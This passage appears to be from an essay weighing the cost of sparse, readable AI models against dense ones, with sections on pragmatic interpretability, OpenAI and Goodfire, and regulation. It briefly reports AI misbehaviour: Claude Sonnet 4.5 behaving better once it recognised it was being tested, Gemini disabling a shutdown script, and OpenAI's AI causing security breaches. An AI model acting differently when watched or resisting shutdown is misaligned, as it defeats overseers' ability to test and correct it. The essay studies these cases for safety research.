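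Competition makes even the small sacrifices hard for developers to accept. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Gao has also called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

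These payments suggest that developers will pay a few per cent more, or perhaps 25 per cent more, for protection that they can add to a model they already have. None of them suggests that a developer would accept a 100-fold increase in the cost of its main product.

### Is complete understanding worth paying for?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether they should try to understand models completely. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for this but has mostly stopped. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it now picks problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest method first and measures progress on a concrete task.

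The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers found a pattern in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field years to develop, did no better than this simple subtraction.

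Nanda's team had a similar experience with its own models. Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, so the researchers started by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown came first. It always complied once the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, so they did not need to find a circuit.

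Such methods cost almost nothing and work on the models that people actually use. The team doesn't consider very small language models, such as the smallest GPT-2, a reliably useful setting because they may have quirks that larger models lack. It wants a stronger justification for studying them. By that standard, OpenAI's sparse models would need to help with a real safety problem to justify a larger budget.

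The team doesn't tell others to give up on complete understanding, and it can't rule out that more time and investment would achieve it. Nanda personally sounds more pessimistic. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

Gao disagrees, and compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the picture that builds up can be badly wrong, whereas a proper debugger reveals many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail, which matters if future AI systems are very different from today's.

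Progress towards that goal is hard to judge. Gao says that every existing interpretability method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones. A developer deciding whether to spend $100 million might reasonably ask for stronger evidence than those tests provide.

A sceptic who replied to Gao's essay thinks complete understanding is unattainable even in principle. To be certain of an explanation, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it, and no person can hold that much detail in mind. Looser explanations have practical problems too, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate when researchers delete one. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that models may learn to evade simple detectors, while a deeper understanding could let developers fix the underlying cause. This reader thought it might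 be fair to allow ten years and a lot of AI labour.

### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI has recently shown interest in spending much more on interpretability, though apparently not on sparse training. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to the article, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The article also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was especially interested in the work of Cammarata, who argues that ordinary dense models are already fairly readable.

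The reported price is more than ten times the $440 million in the table for repeating GPT-3's training run with a sparse model at the highest multiplier, so lack of money is unlikely to be what stops OpenAI from training one. The two prices don't measure how much OpenAI values each approach, because Goodfire comes with staff, products and methods for models that OpenAI already runs. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also expresses the belief that people can engineer frontier systems that are understandable.

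OpenAI and Goodfire are already working together. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees.

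The breaches immediately affected spending. Axios reported that, according to Altman, one of them forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. An accident that nobody could explain from a model's behaviour would probably increase funding for ambitious interpretability more than any essay would. It might not help sparse training, though, because investigators would want to understand the dense model that caused it.

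### What could change the answer

Cheaper methods are the most obvious possibility. A tenfold improvement would still leave sparse models 10 to 100 times as expensive as dense ones. That is far too much for most products, but the GPT-3 run would fall to between $4.4 million and $44 million. Gao and colleagues are interested in combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, so that the model uses only some of its nonzero weights on each token. They hope this would make sparse models more efficient and easier to understand.

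Gao also suggests making only part of a network sparse and training it so that a chosen behaviour ends up in that part. If that behaviour would take 0.1% of a dense model's computation, a sparse part that needs 100 times as much computation would add about 10% to the total, and one that needs 1,000 times as much would double it. A 10% increase is within the range that developers have accepted for classifiers. Researchers would then need to show that the behaviour stays in the sparse part, since a refusal circuit is little use if the dense part can override it.

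Developers could also leave the weights dense and give the features few connections to one another. Gao mentions Jacobian sparse autoencoders, which try to do this for an existing model and so, like the cheaper kinds of sparsity, avoid the cost of training a new one. But Gao considers weight sparsity the most straightforward way to be sure that the connections are sparse.

Regulation could remove some of the competitive pressure by making sparse training mandatory for every developer, but the rules now under discussion don't require readable weights. Amodei's proposals, which Lifland quotes and mostly supports, include risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models. A developer could satisfy most of these with behavioural tests and other evidence that is easy to produce.

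A stricter rule would also have to cover more than one country. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only US companies had to use sparse models, and the multiplier set them back more than three years, the delay would be several times longer than their lead. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement. Under such an agreement, developers might have the time and the reason to try expensive methods, but they could also spend that time on methods that work with dense models.

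The cost multiplier matters least where a small model is good enough. Amodei points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some decisions, such as mortgage approvals, legally require an explanation, which keeps opaque models out of those uses. If a small dense model could assess each application for a thousandth of a cent, a lender with a million applications a year would spend $10 a year on computing. A sparse model at 1,000 times the price would cost only $10,000 a year.

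Lenders can already assess income, debts and repayment history with a scoring formula or a short list of yes-or-no questions, and an applicant can understand the result more easily than a diagram of neurons. A sparse language model would be more useful for decisions that depend on free text, such as a doctor's notes. It would have to read that text well enough to be trusted, but today's sparse models write simple stories and complete lines of Python.
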